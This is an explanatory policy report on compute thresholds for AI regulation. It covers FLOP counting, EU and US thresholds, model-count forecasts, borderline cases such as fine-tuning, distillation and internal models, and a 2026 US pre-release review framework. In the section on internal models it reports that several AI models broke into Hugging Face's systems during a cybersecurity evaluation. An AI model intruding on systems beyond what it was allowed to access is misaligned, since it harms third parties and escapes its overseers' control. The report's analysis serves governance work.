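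For a model with 40 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, C is 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model falls below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP regardless of its capabilities. Many developers now build models that send each token through only a small part of the network, so this model might have a trillion parameters in total. The additional parameters increase what the model can store but don't increase C. The developer could train the model on 41 trillion tokens and still stay below the threshold.

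### Counting by the same rules

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by leading AI companies. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute gives seven principles for making developers' figures comparable. The Forum recommends counting every operation equally, however many digits of precision the chip uses. It allows developers either to apply a formula based on the model's design or to use the cruder method of multiplying chip time by the chip's peak speed. It also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent.

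Other principles limit what developers count and report. Developers often delete intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The Forum would not count the repeated calculations, because they add nothing to the model. It would also not count compute used on versions that a developer tried and discarded. Parts of a system count as one model only if the developer has trained them together at some point, so a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter are two models. If several variants of one foundation model pass the threshold, the developer would report only the best one in each period of, say, six months.

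The method of counting compute can decide whether a run is in scope. If a developer repeats the whole first stage of processing to save memory, its chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula then appears in the hardware records as nearly 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. A scope clause should name one method and ask developers within 10 per cent of the threshold to report anyway.

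The principle on discarded versions suits reports about finished models but not advance notice, because nobody knows on the first day of a run whether the developer will keep the result. A scheme about training runs should count each run at its planned total compute, including runs that later fail. The clause must also specify whether later training, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the total.

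### Where the three common numbers came from

The 10^26 threshold dates from October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. As a stopgap, developers were to report on models above 10^26 operations until the Secretary of Commerce had defined better technical conditions. The threshold was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, so at first it covered only future models. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, xAI released Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's records. No model in those records exceeded the threshold while the order was in force, although developers also had to report planned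 runs.

The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended. California's legislators had already combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. In SB 53, they kept the threshold and dropped the cost condition.

Biden's order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". This would have covered Cedar, whose run will use twice that amount. Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute is the right test for such models. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, the quality of their data matters more, and researchers have published little on how their abilities grow with scale. The word "primarily" also lets developers avoid the lower threshold by mixing in other data. A drafter who wants a biological clause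 could start from 10^23, but should define the data more carefully than the order did and expect some dangerous models to fall below the threshold.

EU lawmakers chose 10^25 FLOP when only the largest models exceeded it. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra.

The EU's other threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is unrelated to the American biological threshold. The European Commission uses it to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, provided that the model can also produce text, speech, or images or video from a written prompt. A draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts looked at eight small models, with between 600 million and 3.8 billion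 parameters, that had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. By the estimate above, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models at that level in July 2025, and possibly 126 more. For the higher thresholds, Epoch AI's list of models stops in mid-2025, so a forecast is the best guide to the count at the end of 2026.

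| Threshold | Origin | Consequence of crossing it | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Basic duties for general-purpose models | At least 201 in July 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, adopted June 2024 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate and reduce risks | 33 known in mid-2025; about 77 forecast for the end of 2026 |
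| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023; now in state laws | Reports to the federal government under the order; publication and incident reporting under SB 53 | 2 known in April 2025; 24 to 30 forecast for the end of 2026 |

The number of models overstates the work of running a disclosure scheme, because many come from the same developers. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list above 10^25 FLOP came from only twelve developers, and Google and OpenAI accounted for about half of the models. A secretariat that deals with each developer once or twice a year has much less work than one that opens a file for every model. Still, Epoch AI found another 22 models that it could not confidently place below 10^25 FLOP, because their developers had published too little information.

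### How fast the numbers grow

The forecast for 10^25 FLOP comes from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They expected the total compute used for AI to grow about fourfold a year. This rate is a compromise between the faster historical trend and a slower, detailed forecast of chip supply, and they acknowledge that the weights are subjective. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, because they expect serving users and running experiments to take a growing share.

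Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest consistently used about 90 per cent of the compute, models ten to a hundred times smaller than the largest used about 9 per cent, and so on down. They assumed that this pattern would hold and that the largest run would use between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. They then ran a simulation that drew models at random in each size band until the band's compute was used up. They repeated this 1,000 times with varying assumptions and counted the models above each threshold.

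The table gives their median estimate of the running total at the end of each year, with the range they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true total.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

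The number of new models grows each year. Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its ranges, though sometimes close to the edge. This is only a moderately hard test because the ranges are wide. For 2023, the method gave a range of 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP, and the database count was 54.

The totals are probably too low, because the database includes only models notable for their cost, use, influence or performance. These omissions matter little near the frontier but a great deal far below it. The number of models a law or scheme covers will also differ from these totals, because some models will be sold only in countries where it doesn't apply, and modified versions of others may count as new models.

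Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead started its forecast from investment in the largest run. It predicted about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 under less favourable assumptions to 80 under more favourable ones, and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its near-term forecast agrees with Kumar and Manning's, which is encouraging, although both use the same database.

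A scheme that sets the threshold for its core category at 10^26 FLOP today should plan for two or three dozen existing models, and for three times as many within two years. That is manageable if developers submit only a short notice for each model. If they submit full risk assessments and experts read each one, the scheme will need more experts or a higher threshold.

### Thresholds tied to the largest run

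A clause can cover any run that uses at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, instead of setting a fixed threshold. If the largest run has used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, which covers Alder's run of 3 × 10^26 but not Birch's of 3 × 10^25. If a rival then completes a run of 4 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 and Alder's run is no longer covered, although nothing about its model has changed.

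Such a clause keeps the workload steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. If the clause covers only runs at least about a third as large as the largest, the median falls to between 6 and 8.

If the threshold moves with the largest run, Alder cannot be sure when it plans a run that the same threshold will apply on the day the run starts. Setting the threshold also requires knowing how much compute the largest run used, and many developers keep that figure secret. When Epoch AI infers compute from a model's benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a threshold based on them could be off by as much. Kumar and Manning suggest setting the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of the period. A scheme for training runs could also promise that the threshold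 in force when a developer commits its chips will apply to the whole run.

More seriously, a moving threshold can release dangerous models from scope. The compute behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, a pace at which a threshold tied to the largest run rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Training methods also improve in that time, so a run just below the new threshold will probably produce a better model than a run of the same size that developers had to declare eighteen months earlier. As Kumar and Manning point out, the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its being ahead of the rest. A relative threshold may satisfy two rivals who mainly fear falling behind each other, but it should not satisfy a government worried about models helping with pathogens, because a virus is no less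 dangerous when better models exist.

### How well compute predicts ability and risk

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds language models, collects the main objections to using compute as a threshold. Cleaner data, better designs and improvements made after training can all raise a model's ability without much extra compute. The paper gives the example of Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion.

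The example is less damaging than it looks, because parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained the small Llama on 15 trillion. Falcon has about twenty times as many parameters, but by the 6 × N × D estimate it used only about five times as much compute. Still, the smaller model overcame that fivefold disadvantage, and it came out less than a year after Falcon.

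*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. A threshold meant to track a constant level of ability would then have to halve every nine months. A threshold of 10^26 set in October 2023 would now be about 5 × 10^24, which is lower than the EU's threshold.

One proposed remedy is to count effective compute, which adjusts a run's compute for gains from better methods. If new methods need only a quarter of the old compute for the same result, a run of 10^25 FLOP that uses them counts as 4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now. The figure depends on the performance measure chosen, nobody can know it reliably before training, and publishing it could reveal how far ahead a company's methods are.

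A newer difficulty is that models can gain ability by reasoning at the time of use, which gave o1-mini part of its ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes duties based on the compute a model uses while answering. The paper suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may require only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or makes many attempts. If this trade-off held generally, any developer could train a model with a hundredth of the threshold compute and make up the difference when the model is used.

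Recent experiments suggest that longer reasoning does not fully substitute for training a larger model. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models and found that using more compute to answer a question raised accuracy only up to a point. When a problem was too hard for a model, extra compute did not make up for it. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five sizes of model from one family, each on more than 4,000 reasoning problems. The larger models solved harder problems, and the size of problem they could handle grew steadily with the number of parameters. The largest model had only 70 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to frontier models.

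*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how well a model can do on a given test after its developer has finished improving it, using only the compute of the main training run. The best results at each level of compute followed a smooth curve that rises and then flattens. However, individual models with similar compute differed widely, and in mathematical reasoning the whole curve shifted upward from one generation to the next. Compute is therefore a fair guide to the best performance developers can currently get out of a run, but it predicts a particular model's performance poorly. For skills like mathematics, a compute threshold chosen in 2023 now corresponds to a much stronger model.

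The link between a model's ability and its risk is weaker still. Cohere compares using compute to judge risk to judging electrical danger by wattage, when the danger depends on whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a bare wire. A weak model can do harm in a hospital, and good training may make a powerful one safe. Some dangerous models are also tiny by frontier standards. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool, to look for poisons, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

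Heim and Koessler accept most of this and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they defend it only as a first filter, with evaluations to decide what precautions each model needs. *Beyond Training*, although it criticizes compute thresholds, also concludes that they are useful for a first screening. Other regulators use similar filters. For instance, the EU's law on online services requires a risk assessment from any platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU, with no prior finding that the platform is harmful.

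This answers the complaint that compute thresholds burden harmless models, since an evaluation can release a developer from further duties. It helps less with models the threshold misses, because nobody evaluates a model that never entered the scheme. The usual remedy is to add a margin of safety by setting the threshold lower. Improvements after training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, so a drafter worried about models at the 10^26 FLOP level might set the threshold for notice at 10^25. Birch would then have to give notice, and Alder's duties would not change. No margin is wide enough to cover models as small as MegaSyn or Cedar's, so they need a clause based on data.

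### Who may change the number, and when

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, but there can also be reasons to raise it. Evaluators may find that models just above the threshold are harmless, defenders may learn to cope with them, or falling prices may put universities and small firms over the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips do not make a run of a given size more dangerous. They only change who can afford it, so a regulator that raises the threshold for this reason is accepting more risk in return for less paperwork. That may be sensible, but whoever makes the change should openly acknowledge the added risk.

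Biden's order and the EU AI Act both provide for updates to their thresholds, but neither sets a date for them. Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the heads of the defence, foreign affairs, energy and intelligence services. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a new vote on the whole.

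Governments have done poorly at keeping their thresholds current. Trump cancelled the American threshold before anyone had revised it. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the EU threshold. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to prepare for other duties but did not defer those for general-purpose models.

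Fixed review dates might have helped. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey that found US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval to follow. All the agencies said that reviews had led to real improvements at least sometimes. Heim and Koessler would have regulators review the threshold at least every couple of months. That is reasonable for monitoring, but developers would find it hard to plan around a threshold that changed so often.

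A voluntary scheme has no legislature to rescue it from an outdated number, so its text should contain the whole procedure. One workable version has five steps:

1. Every six months, on dates fixed in the text, the secretariat publishes how many runs and developers the threshold covered, what such a run now costs, and the latest estimates of progress in algorithms.
2. A technical panel, with no members employed by the developers in the scheme, compares these figures with evaluation results for models just above and just below the threshold.
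3. The panel may propose a higher number only if evaluators have tested models in the band that would leave the scheme and found no serious danger. It should propose a lower one if a model below the line turns out to have a dangerous ability.
4. The members vote on the proposal within two months. If they cannot agree, the old number stays.
5. A new number applies only to runs that start at least three months after the vote, by which time a developer can still adjust its plans.

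The threshold deliberately stays the same during a deadlock. A fixed number covers more models every year, which gives developers who want relief a reason to supply the evidence for raising it. If the threshold rose automatically, they could wait instead. Rival states may insist that every member agree to any change. The opening number would then matter more, because they may have to keep it for years.

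If disclosure has two levels, their compute thresholds can change separately. The lower threshold can stay at 10^25 FLOP for several years, because even the 165 models that Kumar and Manning forecast by the end of 2028 would mean only a few dozen short notices a year. The upper threshold can start at 10^26 FLOP and rise when the evidence supports an increase.

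## Deciding the borderline cases

A developer can't apply a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP until the drafter has decided which computation counts towards it. Developers train a model in several stages, train it on the output of other models, keep it for their own use or share the work with partners. If the scope clause leaves these cases open, each developer will decide them for itself, probably in its own favour.

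### Later training

A model gets most of its general abilities from one long first run, called pre-training, and developers then train it further. In fine-tuning, they continue with a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and software adjusts its parameters to make successful approaches more likely. This later training used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, they estimate that later training took about 20 per cent of the total compute.

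Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. A scheme with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers neither stage if it counts them separately. If it adds them, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is in scope. Separate counting would let a developer avoid reporting a run of any size by dividing it into enough stages.

SB 53 adds the stages together and, according to AGORA's copy of the text, explicitly counts both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) lead to the same result when one developer does all the work, because they treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run and anything the developer does afterwards as work on the same model.

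The Commission has a different test for a company that modifies somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, the company takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If a second company carried out the reinforcement learning in the example, it would exceed that limit, because 3 × 10^25 is 37.5 per cent of 8 × 10^25. It would also have to notify the Commission, because the base model is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If it used 2.5 × 10^25, or 31 per cent, it would normally have no developer's duties. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk.

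| Rule | Who does the reinforcement learning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages counted separately, threshold of 10^26 | Either | 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 | Neither stage covered |
| SB 53 | The same developer | 1.1 × 10^26 in total | Covered |
| SB 53 | Another company | Each company has used less than 10^26 | Probably neither company covered |
| EU guidelines | The same developer | 8 × 10^25 is already above 10^25 | Covered from pre-training onwards |
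| EU guidelines, one-third test | Another company | 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5 per cent | The second company takes on duties |

The third row shows a possible gap in SB 53, under which each developer is assessed by the compute it has itself used or intends to use. If two unrelated companies contribute 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations to the same model, it is a frontier model, but apparently neither company is a frontier developer.

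The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original training compute because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, minor changes to large models would count while major changes to small ones would not. But one third is a high threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning with about 2 per cent of the original training compute raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent. The Commission itself accepts that few modifications currently reach a third, and says the test is meant mainly for the future.

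Erben and colleagues would have the second company give notice once it is reasonably certain that the original compute plus its own will pass the threshold. This closes the gap in the example, but if the base model is already over the threshold, anyone who fine-tunes it even briefly would have to report. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, avoided this by counting a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to a California Assembly analysis. The bill would still have missed the second company in the example, because the base model was below 10^26 FLOP.

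A voluntary scheme could have a second company report if the combined training compute passes the threshold and its own contribution is at least, say, 10^25 FLOP. A single developer would file one notice for all the stages it has planned.

Some developers may also come to train their models continuously, with no clear first or last day. Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers give notice when they commit to a programme of training that they expect to pass the threshold within a set period. A year would be a reasonable period.

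### Teacher models and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Alder, the large laboratory from the earlier examples, might use its 3 × 10^26 FLOP model as a teacher. Generating the training material takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student on it takes 2 × 10^25. The student's compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP if only its own training counts, 2.5 × 10^25 if generating the material also counts, and 3.25 × 10^26 if the teacher's training counts too.

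The highest figure follows from the rules that Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). They would count everything a developer spends on a project, including data preparation, teacher models and abandoned versions, because they expect developers to move work into any category that is exempt. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the cost of R1, the stronger model that served as a teacher. For the same reason, they criticise the Frontier Model Forum's counting rules for leaving out discarded versions.

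Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind models and data that a developer gets free from others, because that compute may be unknown and anyone else could use the same resources. But a developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then continuing to train the free version. They therefore suggest still counting anything that the same developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began. If a developer buys answers from another company's closed model, it would estimate the compute behind them from the price. An itemised report would list each estimate and exemption so that an auditor could question it.

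The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model but includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues also exclude the teacher's training compute, because nobody can reliably work out how much of it contributed to the student. They would also exclude the compute for synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, although they acknowledge that the recitals of the EU AI Act list synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

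A count that leaves out the compute used to generate training data can miss most of the total. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, more than 500 times less. They would count the compute used to generate this data because the data depends on the state of the model in training, and the same reasoning applies to the attempts a language model makes during reinforcement learning. If two-thirds of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example went into generating attempts, a developer that counted only the parameter updates would report a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the threshold.

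Counting the teacher's compute in full can bring too many small models into scope. If Alder distils twelve small models from one teacher, each is assigned the teacher's 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so even a model that fits on a phone is covered. Casper and colleagues recognise that covering closely related models separately could create redundant duties, and suggest that policymakers might cover developers or model families instead. For a scheme about training runs, the Commission's rule is a better basis for the threshold. The developer could list its distilled models in an update to the teacher's notice, with the compute spent on each. If it never declared the teacher, it should add the teacher's compute to the student's.

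Researchers also disagree about whether to exempt safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold does not discourage it. The developer would have to justify each exemption in its report. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. Their argument is stronger where advance notice is concerned, because a short notice is unlikely to deter anyone from safety training, and the exemption would require somebody to judge the purpose of each stage before it starts. Testing is easier to exempt because it does not change the model, and the Commission excludes it.

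### Models used only inside the company

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In an update that month, OpenAI (2026) described the pre-release model involved as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI later called this model the primary driver of the incident and compared its scale to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models. A notice due at the start of training would have covered the prototype if the run was above the threshold, but a disclosure due at release would not have.

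Internal models also matter because they could do AI research autonomously. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies this as one of the most consequential uses a company can make of them. A company could use an unreleased model to build its successor, and outsiders would see at most the successor.

SB 53 partly covers models that are used only internally. It requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than mainly developing or evaluating it. A purely internal model therefore never requires this report. It appears only in the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send the state, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

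The position in the EU is less certain. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that runs part of a company's customer service would probably count as placed on the market. A research prototype might not, since the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

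*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal deployment and examines objections to them, including the exception for scientific research. After the Hugging Face incident, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the model that did most of the work. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warned companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is out of scope.

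Members of a voluntary scheme can avoid this argument by leaving release out of the scope clause, but they would still have to address it in the publication rules. If developers can protect trade secrets by withholding the start date and compute figure from the public until release, those details will never be published for a model that is never released. The text should therefore set a publication deadline, perhaps twelve months after training ends. It should also ask developers to update the trusted recipient before they start using the model widely in their own work, because the risk to outsiders can begin then.

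### Specialised models

Lowering a general compute threshold to 10^23 FLOP would not reliably bring Cedar's biological model into scope, because most definitions also require a model to be general-purpose. Under SB 53, it would not be a foundation model even with a thousand times the compute, because its training data and range of tasks are narrow.

The Commission's guidelines have a similar effect. They give examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, that are nevertheless out of scope because they can do only a narrow set of tasks. The examples include models that play chess, transcribe speech or simulate the weather. These exclusions are sensible for duties aimed at general-purpose AI, but none of them depends on whether the narrow task is dangerous.

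A drafter who wants to include biological models needs a separate category that does not require models to be general-purpose. The compute threshold could be 10^23 FLOP, as in Biden's revoked order, but that order applied it only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which leaves a large gap. The order would not have covered a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 1 trillion tokens of protein and DNA sequences, because only 9 per cent of its data is biological. Yet at an estimated six operations per parameter per token, training on the biological data alone would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

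The clause could instead count only the compute a developer uses to train a model on biological sequences, whatever else the model learns, and cover any model for which this exceeds 10^23. It should also count later training on such sequences, including by another company. Otherwise, a company could download a large general model and train it on virus sequences while falling far short of the one-third test.

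Such a clause would also cover much harmless work, such as designing enzymes for washing powder. The drafter could limit it to sequences from organisms that cause disease, but a model might learn useful things about viruses from other proteins, and small firms would need expert advice to sort their data. A broad clause that requires only a very short notice is probably more practical. Cedar could state its dates, compute, types of data and a contact person on one page, and the recipient could ask for more if the data looked worrying.

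### Runs that fail, pause or grow

Developers base advance notice on their training plans, which can change. The developer in the first example might have planned to use only 5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, for a total of 8.5 × 10^25, and so filed no notice. If early results are good and the developer raises that stage to 3 × 10^25, the model will cross the threshold two-thirds of the way through it.

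If a developer's first estimate is below the threshold, the Commission expects it to keep tracking its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. The two-week deadline for notice starts when the developer learns that the model will cross the threshold. That is the right starting point, but two weeks is too long for a scheme meant to give warning, because a short stage of later training could be nearly over by then. The developer in the example should correct its position before it uses the additional compute.

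Small changes do not need a correction unless they take a run across the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 per cent, and a scheme could use the same margin for amendments.

| Event | What the developer files | When |
|---|---|---|
| It cancels the run before the start | A withdrawal of the notice | Within two weeks |
| The run fails, or the developer stops it early | The compute used, and whether it has kept the parameters | Within two weeks |
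| The run pauses for more than a month | A new expected end date | As soon as the pause passes a month |
| Planned compute changes by more than 30 per cent, or any change takes the run across the threshold | The new figure and the reason | Before it uses any additional compute; otherwise within two weeks |
| It continues from the parameters of a stopped run | A new notice that includes the earlier compute | Before the new run starts |

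A stopped run still matters if its parameters survive, because they may already be capable and somebody could steal them. SB 53 partly accounts for this by covering a developer that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, whether or not the training finishes. The rule in the last row prevents a developer from resetting the count by stopping at 9 × 10^25 and starting again from the same parameters. The Commission similarly counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model.

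A developer that expects criticism whenever its forecast turns out wrong will give vague figures or wait until it is certain. The scheme should therefore treat a prompt correction as compliance, and publicly find a developer in breach only if it knew about a change and did not report it.

### Runs shared between companies or countries

Two unrelated companies might each contribute 6 × 10^25 FLOP to training one model. The run exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but each partner can say that its own share does not. Casper and colleagues would close this loophole by treating formal partners as a single developer. SB 53's rule on affiliates would not close it, because independent partners are not under common control.

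Partners may also train separate models and then join them. If ten partners each train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and combine the parameters into one model, the total under the Commission's rule is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component of a system built from separately trained models, because joining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They concede that developers could hide compute this way, and would reconsider if any did. For joint projects, adding up the compute, as the Commission does, is safer, with any shared base model counted only once.

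When more than one company is involved in a training run, the scheme must settle who files the notice. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that has another company develop a model and puts it on the market under its own name is responsible for it. In a consortium, the coordinator is usually responsible, but the consortium itself can be, and the Commission decides case by case. These rules work for a model about to go on the market, but before training starts, there may be no product and the partners may not have agreed who will sell it. The scheme should ask the partners to name one reporting company in their contract and hold each of them responsible until they do. If one partner has not joined the scheme, the member should report the whole run, including its partner's share of the compute.

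When the partners come from different countries, or the chips are in a third, several governments have an interest in the same run. The Seoul commitments refer only to a company's home government, so the country hosting the data centre may not be notified. The reporting company could send the full notice to its own government and a shorter version, with the dates, total compute and names of the partners, to the other governments concerned. Both versions should carry the same reference number so that governments comparing records don't count one run twice.

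## The United States review framework of 2026

In August 2026, the Trump administration completed a voluntary framework that lets US officials examine certain AI models before their developers release them. Developers give officials access to an existing model but no notice of the training run that produced it. The framework is still useful to anyone drafting a scope clause as a working example of a narrow scope defined by ability. It has no compute threshold, so nobody has to decide how to count fine-tuning or synthetic data. Instead, a developer has to know whether its model is good enough at breaking into computers to meet a classified government standard.

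### From testing agreements to an executive order

In May 2026, AI developers agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluate their upcoming models. A framework open to every developer needs a clause defining which models it covers, but an agreement between one company and one agency can leave this mostly undefined because the two can decide each time which model to test.

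White House officials were already working on something broader. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that the leading companies were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures, and that an agreement might be only weeks away. The officials worried mainly about hacking. In April, Anthropic had strictly limited the release of its Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

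Officials softened the plan as they rewrote it. An early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Politico reported in May that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing advanced models, according to the Miami Herald. Trump postponed the order that month. The version he signed on 2 June cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

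IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites anonymous accounts of three camps within the administration. One, which included the investor David Sacks, wanted to leave innovation alone. A second, led by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. The third, which included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look. The signed order largely follows the third camp's approach.

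An intelligence agency took the leading role in the order, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no role, despite its new testing agreements. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions from Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter about the center's lack of a role.

### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, makes that decision but must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director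 and the president's science adviser.

Read literally, this provision lets the NSA director set the threshold, but it doesn't settle who applies it to a particular model. A developer may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development qualifies. This is the closest the order comes to advance notice, because a developer could ask during training, but the developer chooses whether and when to ask.

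If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these organisations, which get a covered model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. If Alder, the large closed laboratory from the earlier examples, planned to give its model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April, officials could have it from 30 January. The order sets no minimum, so Alder could also offer only three days of access.

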